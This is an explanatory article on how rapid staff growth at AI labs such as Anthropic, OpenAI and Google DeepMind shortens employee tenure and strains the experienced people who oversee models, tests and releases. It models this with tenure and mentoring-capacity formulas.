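# Staffing and experience retention in rapidly growing AI labs

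## Experienced staff and rapid growth at AI labs

AI labs are organisations that develop large AI models and release them to the public or to business customers. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, the main AI division of Google. All three have at least doubled their staff since 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI have grown much faster than that. The topic of staffing and experience retention covers how this growth affects the supply of people who know a lab's models, tools and past mistakes well enough to check others' work, and how a lab can keep such people, train more of them and use their time well.

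Staffing and experience retention matter most for oversight, which is the human work of checking models, tests, releases, security and AI agents, with the authority to stop or change them. Someone who may only comment on a release therefore does not oversee it. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction.

### Oversight tasks

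Much of this work starts with evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it would help a user make a weapon. To design one, a lab needs people who understand the danger, and it can hire them from outside. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before a model goes live. Interpreting the results also requires knowledge of the lab's own tests and models. A chemist can judge whether an answer would help a poisoner, but to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a faulty test, she has to know how the lab's test software behaves and what earlier models scored on it.

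Staff also have to monitor training runs. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, during which staff track measures such as the loss (the model's average prediction error) and decide whether an unusual reading comes from a passing disturbance, a hardware fault or a problem in the data. Stopping a run wastes expensive computing time, but continuing may waste more. Few people have done this work at the largest scale. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the researchers and engineers with the experience to train frontier models (the most capable models of their day) as a relatively small group.

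People who approve releases have to weigh test results, safeguards and known defects against commercial pressure, and sometimes refuse. Experience helps partly because they know which defects the lab let through last time and what happened as a result. It may also give them the standing to delay a launch, which is harder for someone in their second month.

Code reviewers read proposed changes before they enter a lab's shared software, and people who review agents read records of the commands the agents ran. Dangerous changes and commands often look ordinary. Deleting a folder can be routine in one part of a system but disastrous in another, and only someone who knows the system can tell which. This knowledge matters even more during an incident, such as a security breach or a released model misbehaving, because responders have to decide within minutes what they can safely switch off and whom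 to call.

### A judgement that a capable newcomer could get wrong

In an invented example, a lab tests each new model on 200 hacking tasks in a sealed environment and requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 35% of them. The previous model solved 62 tasks (31%), and the new one solves 36 (18%). An engineer who joined the lab two months ago, after ten years in computer security, reviews the result. She checks the arithmetic, confirms that a drop this large is very unlikely to be chance, and reports that the model is well below the threshold.

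Her conclusion is wrong, although her statistics are sound. The new model writes its commands in a slightly different format that the test software cannot read, so the software stopped 110 of the 200 runs and recorded them as failures. In the other 90 runs, the model solved 36 tasks, or 40%. If those runs are a fair sample, the model belongs above the threshold. A colleague who had seen the same fault two models earlier would have distrusted a sudden drop in one score when the model had improved at everything else, and would have checked the records of individual runs before doing any statistics.

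This seems to be partly a failure of engineering rather than staffing. Good test software would count broken runs separately, and a written checklist would have sent the newcomer to the right records. Labs can surely turn much of what their experienced staff know into tools and documents. But somebody has to encounter a fault before anybody can write a check for it, and a lab that changes its models and test software every few months keeps producing faults that no checklist covers. It is also unclear how much of what experienced staff know can be written down at all.

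### Three kinds of experience

The engineer in the example had plenty of experience, but none at this lab. Experience can mean general skill, knowledge of one organisation, or habits of working with particular colleagues, and it helps to distinguish them.

General skill includes knowledge of fields such as statistics, machine learning, security and chemistry, and the judgement that comes from practising them. Economists call it general human capital, and people take it with them when they change employers. AI labs have hired heavily for it. Many of OpenAI's technical staff came from companies with large machine-learning research units, such as Google, Nvidia and Meta, according to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for the technology news site The Information. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,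 as saying in November 2024 that the company had focused on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". The physicists are the clearest case of hiring for general skill, since Anthropic was relying on them to learn the rest of the job quickly.

The engineer lacked knowledge of the organisation's own systems and history, such as which tests break and how, why a team gave up a training method two years ago, and who looks after software that nobody has touched since then. Economists call this firm-specific human capital. It loses most of its value when someone changes employer, and some of it goes out of date even if they stay, because the systems change.

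Habits of working with particular colleagues belong to pairs and teams more than to individuals. For example, if a reviewer writes only when something is seriously wrong, people who have worked with him will act on a two-line note immediately, while others will leave it until the afternoon. The measurable part of this is usually called team familiarity, which is how much a team's members have worked together before.

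Tenure is the time a person has worked at their present organisation. It does not measure general skill, since a security engineer with ten years' experience and a new graduate who start on the same day have the same tenure. It is a rough proxy for organisational knowledge and working habits, which also start near zero and grow with time in the job. Tenure overstates the experience of someone who changed teams last month, and it can understate the experience of colleagues who move together. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him shortly afterwards, as Nolan reports. They had already worked together for years when they joined Anthropic, though their tenure there was zero.

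Short average tenure at a lab therefore suggests a shortage of the local knowledge that mattered in the example, but it does not show that staff are inexperienced in the everyday sense. Many may be among the most skilled people in their field.

Ramp-up time, T, is how long a new hire needs before they can work without supervision. A newcomer is anyone who has been at the organisation for less than T, even if they have had a distinguished career elsewhere. A veteran is anyone who has been there for longer than T, and so can work, and review the work of others, unsupervised. Experience dilution is a fall in the share of veterans in an organisation or team because newcomers arrive faster than they ramp up. It can happen even when nobody leaves and the number of veterans is rising.

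### The headcount record

Public figures for the size of AI labs are patchy. The 2023 figures come from The Information, which counted staff at several AI companies during that year's hiring boom. The later Anthropic figures come from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted on 26 October 2026. Companies file this document with US regulators before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took its staff numbers from the filing.

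This record contains no comparable filing from OpenAI, whose recent headcount figures come from journalists. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2026), in *OpenAI*, an earlier version of The Information's chart, gave roughly 4,000 employees in January 2026. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relayed a Financial Times report of about 4,500 in March and a plan for about 8,000 by the end of the year, for which the newspaper relied on two unnamed people. The Information also published a chart for Google DeepMind, *Google DeepMind* (2025).

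| Lab | Date | Staff | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | EconoTimes, from the registration statement |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the registration statement |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | Later in 2023 | 770 | The Information |
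| OpenAI | January 2026 | About 4,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Tetley, from the Financial Times |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (plan) | About 8,000 | Tetley, from the Financial Times |
| Google DeepMind | About two years before March 2025 | 2,500 | The Information |
| Google DeepMind | By March 2025 | About 5,600 | The Information |

To compare periods of different length it is convenient to use a continuous yearly growth rate, g. If headcount goes from N₀ to N₁ in t years, then

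g = ln(N₁ / N₀) / t

where ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic's rise from 940 to 5,300 took 1.75 years, so g = ln(5.64) / 1.75, or about 0.99. At that rate headcount doubles every eight to nine months, and at least four in five of the people at Anthropic on 30 September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. For OpenAI, from February 2023 to March 2026, g comes to about 0.8. The reported plan for 8,000 would keep OpenAI growing at nearly the same pace.

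The Anthropic series is the more reliable of the two. An independent figure supports its middle point. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year. Contrary Research also reports that Anthropic then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. If so, the slowdown did not last, since headcount rose more than fivefold in the 21 months after the end of 2024.

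The other counts may be out of date. The latest one for OpenAI, in the chart that Palazzolo updated on 16 July 2026, is roughly 4,500, about the same as in March. Either OpenAI barely grew in those months, or the chart repeats an old number. The Information still gave 5,600 for Google DeepMind in September 2025, six months after it first used the figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, warns that a count may already be months old when it is reported.

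Estimates from data vendors do not settle how many people the labs employ. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that market-research firms often give higher staff numbers than the press does, without publishing their methods. For DeepMind, however, Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives a lower number than the press, estimating 4,013 in March 2026. The sources may differ partly because they define DeepMind differently. Google moved several existing teams into the division, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot, so some of the growth from 2,500 to 5,600 was reorganisation, and many of the people transferred already knew Google well. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff, revenue and funding, adds that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not appear in any count of AI employees.

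Not every new employee will become an overseer, either. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs labs were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Research roles made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson point out that job postings are a loose guide to hiring, because one posting may lead to ten hires or none.

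Technical staff at AI labs appear to have grown very fast, but more slowly than total staff. Zeki Data, a British firm whose analysis Nolan reports, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It put that group's yearly growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for Google DeepMind. The figures above show total staff growing by about 200% a year at Anthropic from the start of 2023 and by a little over 120% at OpenAI. The methods and periods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Zeki's figures are probably the better guide for oversight, and they imply that Anthropic's technical staff multiplied by two and a half each year.

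### Whether oversight can keep pace

The amount of work that needs checking has also been growing, by some measures faster than the staff. Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are crude measures of the need for oversight, since much of that code may be trivial and automatic tests can catch many of its errors. But even if only a small, constant fraction of the code needs an experienced reader, demand for such readers has risen far more than fivefold.

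Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, lists a related risk that the company's use of AI in its own research may cause capabilities to advance faster than its ability to develop and validate safety measures. Companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence that this is already happening, but it does show that Anthropic considers the possibility serious enough to disclose to investors.

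A lab with enough money can hire people with general skill almost at once, but it cannot hire veterans, because every new hire starts as a newcomer. Today's veterans can only come from people who were already on the staff one ramp-up time ago. Veterans also have to teach the newcomers, and the time they have left for oversight and other expert work is the lab's oversight capacity. With better tools, or AI systems that do part of the checking, a lab could need fewer veterans for the same amount of work. Whether the number of people fit to oversee a lab's work can grow as fast as the work depends on how long newcomers take to ramp up, how much veteran time they use in the process, and how many veterans stay.

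## How fast hiring shortens tenure

If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of them have less than a year's tenure by year's end, even if nobody has resigned. Similar reasoning gives the full distribution of tenure from the growth rate, g, and the exit rate, q, which is the continuous yearly rate at which staff leave.

### Deriving the tenure distribution

Take a lab with N staff today that has grown at the same rate g for many years. Running the growth backwards, it had N × exp(−gt) staff t years ago, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Some of those people have since left. If everybody is equally likely to leave at any moment, whatever their tenure, a fraction exp(−qt) of them remain. They are the people whose tenure today exceeds t years, so dividing their number by N gives

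share of staff with tenure above t years = exp(−(g + q)t)

Growth lowers this share by adding newcomers. Exits also lower it, because each one removes an existing employee, and a lab that plans to keep growing has to hire a newcomer as a replacement.

The median tenure is the one that half the staff exceed. Setting the share to one half gives (g + q)t = ln 2, which is about 0.693, so

median tenure = 0.693 / (g + q)

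The mean takes one more step. Imagine a graph with tenure along the bottom and, above each value, the share of staff who exceed it. The area under this curve is the mean tenure, because each employee adds to its height for exactly as long as they have worked at the lab. For an exponential curve the area is one divided by the rate of decline:

mean tenure = 1 / (g + q)

Mean tenure is about 44% longer than the median because a few long-serving people pull it up. If g + q = 1, for example, the median is 8.3 months and the mean is 12. In that case, about 37% of staff have more than one year's tenure and 14% have more than two. Replacing t with the ramp-up time T in the first formula gives the share of veterans.

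### Anthropic

Anthropic's growth rate was about 0.99, based on headcounts in EconoTimes. At that rate, the median tenure on 30 September 2026 would have been about 8.4 months if nobody had left.

Some people did leave, and the best public evidence of how many comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, as reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Since a fraction exp(−2q) remains after two years, q is about 0.11. With q rounded to 0.10, the median tenure falls to 7.6 months and the mean to 11.

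Even if nobody left, the 940 people on staff at the end of 2024 would make up only 18% of the 5,300. With q at 0.10, the share would be 15%, or roughly 790 people. The rest of the staff would have joined after 2024, so they could not know from their own work at the company how it tested its models that year.

At the other end of the distribution, the formula puts about 9% of staff in their first 30 days. Anthropic employees need at least 30 days' tenure and special training before they may interview job candidates, according to a company representative quoted in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*. The tenure requirement alone would therefore exclude only that 9%, and employees who have completed the training can interview candidates soon after their first month.

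EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky put the median at roughly nine months. His estimate is close to the result above but adds little support to it. He had no company data on tenure and inferred the figure from Anthropic's young age and rapid growth, so he probably made much the same calculation.

Individual careers provide a better check. Machine Heart's *Anthropic’s Hiring Secret* summarises an analysis of LinkedIn profiles by a pseudonymous researcher, who identified 1,680 engineers at Anthropic in June 2026. Their median tenure was 10 months, and 53% had joined within the past year. Of these engineers, 686 had joined in 2025 and 455 in 2026, which leaves 539, or 32%, who had been there for more than about 18 months. Putting 32% and 1.5 years into the first formula gives g + q of about 0.76. With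 that value, the formula predicts that the median tenure is 11 months and that 53% joined within the past year, so the exponential shape fits these engineers well.

The profiles are less trustworthy. The researcher began with 5,306 that named Anthropic as the current employer. That is about as many people as the company employed three months later, after more hiring, so some profiles probably belonged to contractors or to people who had left. Tenure would also look longer than it is if people were slow to list a new job. Still, engineers may really have longer tenure than other staff if their numbers have grown more slowly.

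### OpenAI

Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts the average tenure of OpenAI's US employees at around 16 months. If this is a mean, g + q is about 0.75, which looks too low because g alone is about 0.8. SignalFire's 67% two-year retention rate for OpenAI implies a q of 0.20. With g + q at 1.0, the mean would be 12 months.

Business Chief gives no source for the 16-month average. Yu, in *Careers at OpenAI*, gives the same number alongside figures that Live Data Technologies, a workforce-data firm, drew from 1,300 LinkedIn profiles covering January 2023 to March 2026. TalentProfile, a recruitment site, attributes the analysis of those figures to Business Insider. The average therefore seems to come from a sample much smaller than OpenAI's staff, and it may be a median or include people who have since left.

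According to the extracts in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, the same analysis has OpenAI growing from around 1,000 employees to more than 4,000, whereas The Information counted only 375 in February 2023. If OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 4,000 between January 2023 and March 2026, g would be about 0.43 and, with q at 0.20, mean tenure would be 19 months. The reported 16 months lies between this result and the earlier one, so it neither confirms the formula nor counts strongly against it.

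*Reflections on OpenAI*, by former employee Calvin French-Owen (2025), allows a more direct test. He writes that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024, and that a year later it had over 3,000 and he was in the top 30% by tenure. If the staff tripled, g was 1.10, and at most a third of them could have been there longer than he had. With q at 0.20, the formula gives 27%. His 30% falls between these figures and implies a median tenure of about seven months in the spring of 2025. He used round numbers, but they are unlikely to be far enough off to change the overall result.

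A seven-month median tenure in 2025 is consistent with a much longer average in March 2026 because growth slowed in between. Going from 3,000 to 4,500 people in ten months gives a growth rate g of about 0.5. When hiring slows, fewer newcomers bring down the average while existing staff gain tenure, so the average rises.

OpenAI's plan for 8,000 staff by the end of 2026 would push tenure down again. At least 3,500 of them, or 44%, would have joined since March, and with q at 0.20 the share would be just over half. The Financial Times, as cited by Business Chief, calculated that the plan meant hiring about 12 people a day. That figure matches the net increase spread over every calendar day, and replacing people who leave would take about three more hires a day. If OpenAI still had only 4,500 employees in mid-July, as in Palazzolo's chart, it would have to add the same 3,500 people in less than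 six months.

### Growth compared with exits

Equal changes in the growth rate g and the exit rate q move the median by the same amount. At the fast-growing labs, however, g is four to ten times as large as q, so reducing exits can lengthen tenure far less than slowing growth can. The table applies the median formula to each lab, then halves each rate in turn. The Google DeepMind row uses Zeki Data's estimate of 27% yearly growth in technical staff and SignalFire's 78% two-year retention rate. This row is the roughest of the three because of transfers from elsewhere in Google.

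| Lab | g | q | Median tenure | With exits halved | With growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.99 | 0.10 | 7.6 months | 8.0 months | 14.0 months |
| OpenAI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.3 months | 9.2 months | 13.9 months |
| Google DeepMind | 0.24 | 0.12 | 23 months | 28 months | 35 months |

Halving exits at Anthropic would lengthen the median by less than two weeks. At DeepMind's slower growth rate it would add almost five months.

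The exit rates are the least reliable numbers in the table. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that SignalFire also found Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, and OpenAI 2.18 times. In a steadily growing lab, this ratio equals (g + q)/q. With g at 0.99, Anthropic's ratio implies a q of about 0.59 and a median tenure of 5.3 months. But at that exit rate only 31% of hires would remain after two years, and SignalFire found that 80% did, so the two findings cannot describe the same staff in the same period.

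The retention rate is more consistent with the ten-month median among engineers, but it covers people who joined when Anthropic was very small, and later hires may behave differently. The choice does not affect the main result. Even with q at 0.59, halving growth would lengthen the median more (to 7.7 months) than halving exits would (to 6.5 months).

Resignations still matter at a fast-growing lab. Of the 940 people at Anthropic at the end of 2024, about 150 would have left by September 2026 with q at 0.10, and about 80 with q at 0.05. Keeping the additional 70 people would hardly change median tenure at a 5,300-person company, but they would all be among its longest-serving staff.

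### Uneven growth and uneven teams

Anthropic has grown fairly steadily. Its headcount more than tripled during 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, and roughly tripled again by the end of 2024. From the start of 2023 to September 2026, g averaged 1.10. Recent hiring affects median tenure most, and there are signs that it sped up. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, an article on a 2026 study of employment at the company by two of its economists and two outside researchers. Tripling in a year would make median tenure 7.6 months even if nobody left. OpenAI's growth has been less regular, which is one reason the formula fits it less well.

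The formula fails badly just after growth stops. If Anthropic stayed at 5,300 people from October 2026, replacing only those who left, its median tenure a year later would be about a year and a half. Setting g to zero in the formula gives almost seven years, which is longer than Anthropic, founded in 2021, will have existed by then. During rapid growth the company's youth hardly matters, because the formula assigns only about ten of the 5,300 people a tenure longer than the company's age.

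People in their first months may also leave at a different rate from those who have stayed for four years, which a single exit rate q does not capture.

A company-wide median can also hide large differences between teams. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 people, 200 researchers have each been there for more than two years, and the other 800 staff, mostly in sales and customer support, joined at an even pace over the past year. The lab's median tenure is seven and a half months, much shorter than any researcher's. Conversely, an old company can have a long median tenure while its new safety team is made up mostly of recent hires.

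The split between technical and other staff explains only a little of this at Anthropic. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff over a year as sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which covers the same study as NDTV. If the whole company tripled over that year, the number of technical staff grew about 2.75-fold and the number of other staff 3.4-fold. Ignoring exits, median tenure would be 8.2 months for technical staff and 6.8 months for the others. Technical staff as a whole were therefore also very new, though particular research teams could have much longer tenure.

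People who have worked at a lab for years may still be new to their current jobs. French-Owen writes that nearly everyone in OpenAI's leadership was doing a drastically different job from the one they had two or three years earlier. They would have known OpenAI's history well, but many had probably managed their current teams for much less time than they had been at the company.

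## How newcomers become experienced, and what it costs veterans

Newcomers learn a lab's systems largely from colleagues who already know them, and those colleagues get less of their own work done while they teach. Software engineers have argued for half a century about how much work is lost this way. Economists have studied a similar problem in companies of all kinds, and it may limit how fast those companies can grow.

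### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer architect Fred Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Engineers still call this Brooks's law, though he admitted that it was an outrageous oversimplification. The law is based on the time and effort that training and communication take.

*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) retells Brooks's example of how training takes up a team's time. Three people have worked on a project for two months when two more join, and each newcomer needs a month of training. During that month the newcomers produce little, and whoever teaches them produces less than before. If the project then misses its next date, the manager will be tempted to add even more people. Brooks predicts, in a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, that doing so would result in a worse product and a later finish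 than giving the original three a new schedule.

Communication costs grow with the number of pairs who may need to talk. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so four people have 6 possible links and eight people have 28. A student exercise, McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes*, makes the effect concrete. Each member of a team of n would produce 0.3 units of work a day without interruption, and communication reduces this by 0.6% times the square of the team's size:

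output per day = 0.3 × n × (1 − 0.006 × n²)

With this formula, output peaks at seven people, ten people produce less than five do, and thirteen produce nothing. The exercise describes the formula as naive. Real organisations divide into teams, so most pairs of employees never need to speak.

McConnell endorsed the law for years before deciding that it was mostly wrong. He argues that projects usually run late because the original estimate was far too optimistic, so nobody can say how late they would have been without the extra staff. A manager who thinks a project is three weeks from completion may be six months away, which is long enough for new people to contribute more work than their training takes up. He also doubts that three people could produce so much in two months that a newcomer would need a month to learn it.

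Newcomers at an AI lab have years of other people's work to learn, so training them may well take as much of veterans' time as Brooks assumed. Because a lab has no completion date, newcomers have time to make up for that time with their own work. But if the lab keeps growing at the same rate, an even larger group of newcomers will need training by the time they do.

Researchers have tested the law mainly on open-source software, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub, and their results conflict. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output per person rises as the number of contributors grows. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a similar result for projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the effect weakened once a team exceeded ten. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the disagreement using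 what they believe is the largest set of GitHub projects prepared for the purpose. Their models consistently linked larger teams with lower output per person, according to a summary in *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a paper on how stable such conclusions are.

A drop in output per person is a weaker finding than Brooks's law, which concerns the whole project. If a team of ten adds an eleventh member and everybody's output falls by 5%, the team still produces 4.5% more than before. The GitHub studies also compare teams by size, whereas training costs depend on how many members are new. A large, stable team has many links between members but little training to do. Open-source contributors also differ from employees, because many make a single change and never return. These studies are therefore weak evidence of what training newcomers costs a company, and the case for that cost rests mostly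 on reasoning and managers' experience.

### Penrose's limit on growth

The economist Edith Penrose made a related argument about whole companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), which Mahoney (2009) summarises in the lecture slides *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*. A company cannot hire managers who already have experience of working there, just as a lab cannot hire veterans. Existing managers have to bring in and train the new ones, so their number limits how many the company can absorb in a given period. If the company expands faster than its people can gain experience with it and with one another, it becomes less efficient. Once the new managers have learned their jobs, they and those who trained them have time for the next expansion.

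This limits how fast a company can grow, whatever its size. The limit also covers habits of working together, since Penrose thought an administrative group was more than a collection of individuals.

Mahoney traces Penrose's ideas to interviews with managers, company visits and business histories. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018) points out that later researchers have seldom tested the limit on growth over consecutive periods. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so the limit is clearly not a hard ceiling. Penrose's argument leaves open how much efficiency a company loses by growing that fast.

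### A model of oversight capacity

A simple model extends Penrose's reasoning from managers to everyone who can check a lab's work. Suppose a lab has grown steadily for years, every newcomer becomes a veteran after exactly T years, and until then each newcomer takes up a share m of one veteran's working time. This share is the mentoring load.

With growth rate g and exit rate q, the tenure formula gives

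veteran share of staff = exp(−(g + q)T)

Everybody else is a newcomer. Dividing the newcomers' share by the veterans' share gives

newcomers per veteran = exp((g + q)T) − 1

and each veteran therefore has left, as a fraction of their working time,

free time = 1 − m × [exp((g + q)T) − 1]

Oversight capacity per employee is the veteran share multiplied by this free time. A value of 0.5 would mean one full-time veteran's worth of oversight and other expert work for every two employees.

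The table compares two firms using illustrative values of one year for T and 0.25 for m, so four newcomers would take up all of one veteran's time. McGill University's exercise also uses 0.25 for m, but as an assumption.

| | Slow-growing firm | Fast-growing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 940 | 5,300 |
| g + q | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Veteran share | 82% | 34% |
| Newcomers per veteran | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Veteran time left after mentoring | 94% | 51% |
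| Oversight capacity per employee | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Total capacity, in full-time veterans | 727 | 902 |

The fast-growing firm has 5.6 times as many staff but only about 1.24 times the capacity. Two-thirds of its people are still learning, and the remaining third spend half their time teaching them.

The staff numbers are Anthropic's at the end of 2024 and in September 2026, and 1.09 is the sum of the growth and exit rates (g + q) estimated for the company. Anthropic was already growing about as fast in 2024 as it did later, so the slow-growing firm does not represent Anthropic in 2024. If g + q was 1.09 at both dates, Anthropic's capacity rose in proportion to its headcount, from about 160 full-time veterans to about 900. Capacity per employee stays the same under steady growth, however fast, but falls when growth speeds up and recovers when it slows.

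Capacity can recover quickly. If the fast-growing firm stopped expanding and replaced only the people who left, with q at 0.10, its capacity a year later would equal that of about 4,700 full-time veterans. If it kept growing for that year, it would have about 14,300 staff but a capacity of only 2,400. This assumes that everyone hired during the boom can learn to work and review unsupervised.

With fast enough growth, mentoring takes up all of the veterans' time. For these values of T and m, that happens when g + q reaches 1.61, or when headcount multiplies by about four and a half each year at the same exit rate. A real lab would probably cut back on mentoring well before then. Newcomers would take longer to ramp up or would start working unsupervised before they were ready, and some would learn from people who had joined only a few months earlier.

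The result also depends heavily on the two assumed values, ramp-up time and the share of a veteran's time that each newcomer takes up. With g + q at 1.09, a ramp-up time of six months would raise capacity per employee from 0.17 to 0.47, while eighteen months would reduce it to zero. Capacity would also be close to zero if each newcomer took up half of a veteran's time instead of a quarter.

### When ramp-up times vary

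New hires do not all take the same time to ramp up. System dynamics, which simulates flows between groups or stocks, is another way to describe their progress. A tutorial for the simulation program Vensim, for example, puts hires into a pool of new workers and moves them into a pool of veterans after they have been briefed. McGill University's exercise suggests moving a constant fraction of the newcomers each week, however recently they joined.

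If the average ramp-up time is T, the number of people becoming veterans each year is the number of newcomers divided by T. For the veterans to grow at rate g while leaving at rate q, this flow has to equal (g + q) times their number. There are then (g + q)T newcomers per veteran, and

veteran share of staff = 1 / (1 + (g + q)T)

When g + q is 1.09 and T is one year, the share is 48% instead of 34%. Oversight capacity per employee doubles from 0.17 to 0.35, and the firm of 5,300 has about 2.5 times the capacity of the firm of 940. Mentoring would take all of the veterans' time only if g + q reached 4, when headcount would grow almost fiftyfold in a year.

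The difference comes mostly from fast learners. With a constant rate, 8% of newcomers become veterans within their first month, while 37% need more than a year. Most newcomers in a fast-growing lab are very recent hires, so counting a few of them as veterans almost immediately adds a lot of capacity. That is too optimistic for complicated work, but a fixed ramp-up time is too pessimistic, because for a given average, any variation between people raises the veteran share.

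A lab should therefore not use this model to decide how many reviewers it needs, because an assumption that outsiders cannot check changes the answer by a factor of two. In both versions, faster growth lowers capacity per employee by more than the fall in the veteran share alone would.

*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) uses a more detailed simulation than the capacity model and reports that the rates at which staff leave, join and settle in can increase a software project's cost and duration by 40% or more. Like the capacity model, the simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to measure how long people take to learn.

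### How long newcomers take

No AI lab appears to have published a ramp-up time for new hires. Two OpenAI engineers, Hum and Marsan (2025), come closest in *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, where they remark that even the best new senior hire cannot judge long-term trade-offs right away, but they do not say how long it takes.

Software companies often measure much earlier milestones. Microsoft wants new engineers to submit their first pull request (a proposed change to shared code) within seven days and their tenth in the next few weeks, according to *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026). The first may only correct a typo, and an engineer can meet both targets months before they can recognise a dangerous change in someone else's code.

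*Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) notes that the end of the process is often uncertain. It also depends on the task, so a lab has many ramp-up times. The model's one-year value represents the slower ones, such as the time it takes to learn to decide alone whether a surprising score should delay a release.

A fixed training period may not be enough even when the work is well defined, as Boeing found. Johnstone (2024), in *How Green Was My Labor*, quotes a 1997 report that the company had hired 32,000 workers in 18 months and given them five weeks' training before they started. Executives conceded that many were still not fully prepared, and one mentioned the "penalty" of people learning on the job. When Boeing began producing the 747 about thirty years earlier, fewer than half of the workers it hired became normally productive.

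In the capacity model, everybody who stays for T years becomes a veteran. If half of them failed and left at that point, the fast-growing firm would have almost four newcomers per veteran instead of two, and mentoring would take 99% of the veterans' time. AI labs select their staff far more carefully than an aircraft factory recruiting in a hurry, so a failure rate that high seems unlikely. But every hire who takes up a veteran's time and then leaves reduces the capacity available for oversight.

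### Tools that shorten the ramp-up

Labs can reduce ramp-up time below a year. McConnell observes that good documentation and design make training less laborious, and AI assistants can now answer many of the questions newcomers used to ask colleagues. Because capacity is so sensitive to T, even a modest reduction in T would be valuable.

Houck and colleagues report that a Microsoft organisation of about 4,000 developers deliberately gave new hires a trivial first task, partly to see whether it could game the company's measure of onboarding speed. The time to a first pull request improved by 30%, and these hires submitted 23% more pull requests than a control group over their first twelve months. In interviews, they said the task was useful because it had them set up their software and learn the team's tools and language. An AI onboarding tool called FirstMate reduced the time to a first pull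 request by 65% by automating setup, documentation search and introductions to the code.

The company produced these figures itself and gives few details of its method, and Houck and colleagues warn that more pull requests do not necessarily mean more valuable work. It is even less certain how much of the ramp-up such a tool affects. If it shortened the whole year by 65%, the fast-growing firm's capacity per employee would rise from 0.17 to 0.60. If it shortened only the first month by 65%, capacity would rise to 0.20. The smaller figure is probably closer, because FirstMate speeds up setup and searching, while learning to judge other people's work takes most of the year.

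An assistant that answers routine questions may help more by saving veterans' time than by speeding up newcomers' learning. Reducing m from 0.25 to 0.15 would raise capacity per employee to 0.24 even if newcomers learned no faster. They might learn more slowly if they stopped working problems out for themselves, which would cancel some of the gain.

AI could also let a lab hire fewer people. In autumn 2025, Hum and Marsan's team of four engineers built the Android version of OpenAI's video app Sora in 28 days. They kept the team small because of Brooks's law. They estimate that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote 85% of the code. However, each Codex session needed its own introduction to the project, and the engineers always had work waiting for review. Hum and Marsan concluded that every additional "pair of hands", even a virtual one, adds coordination work.

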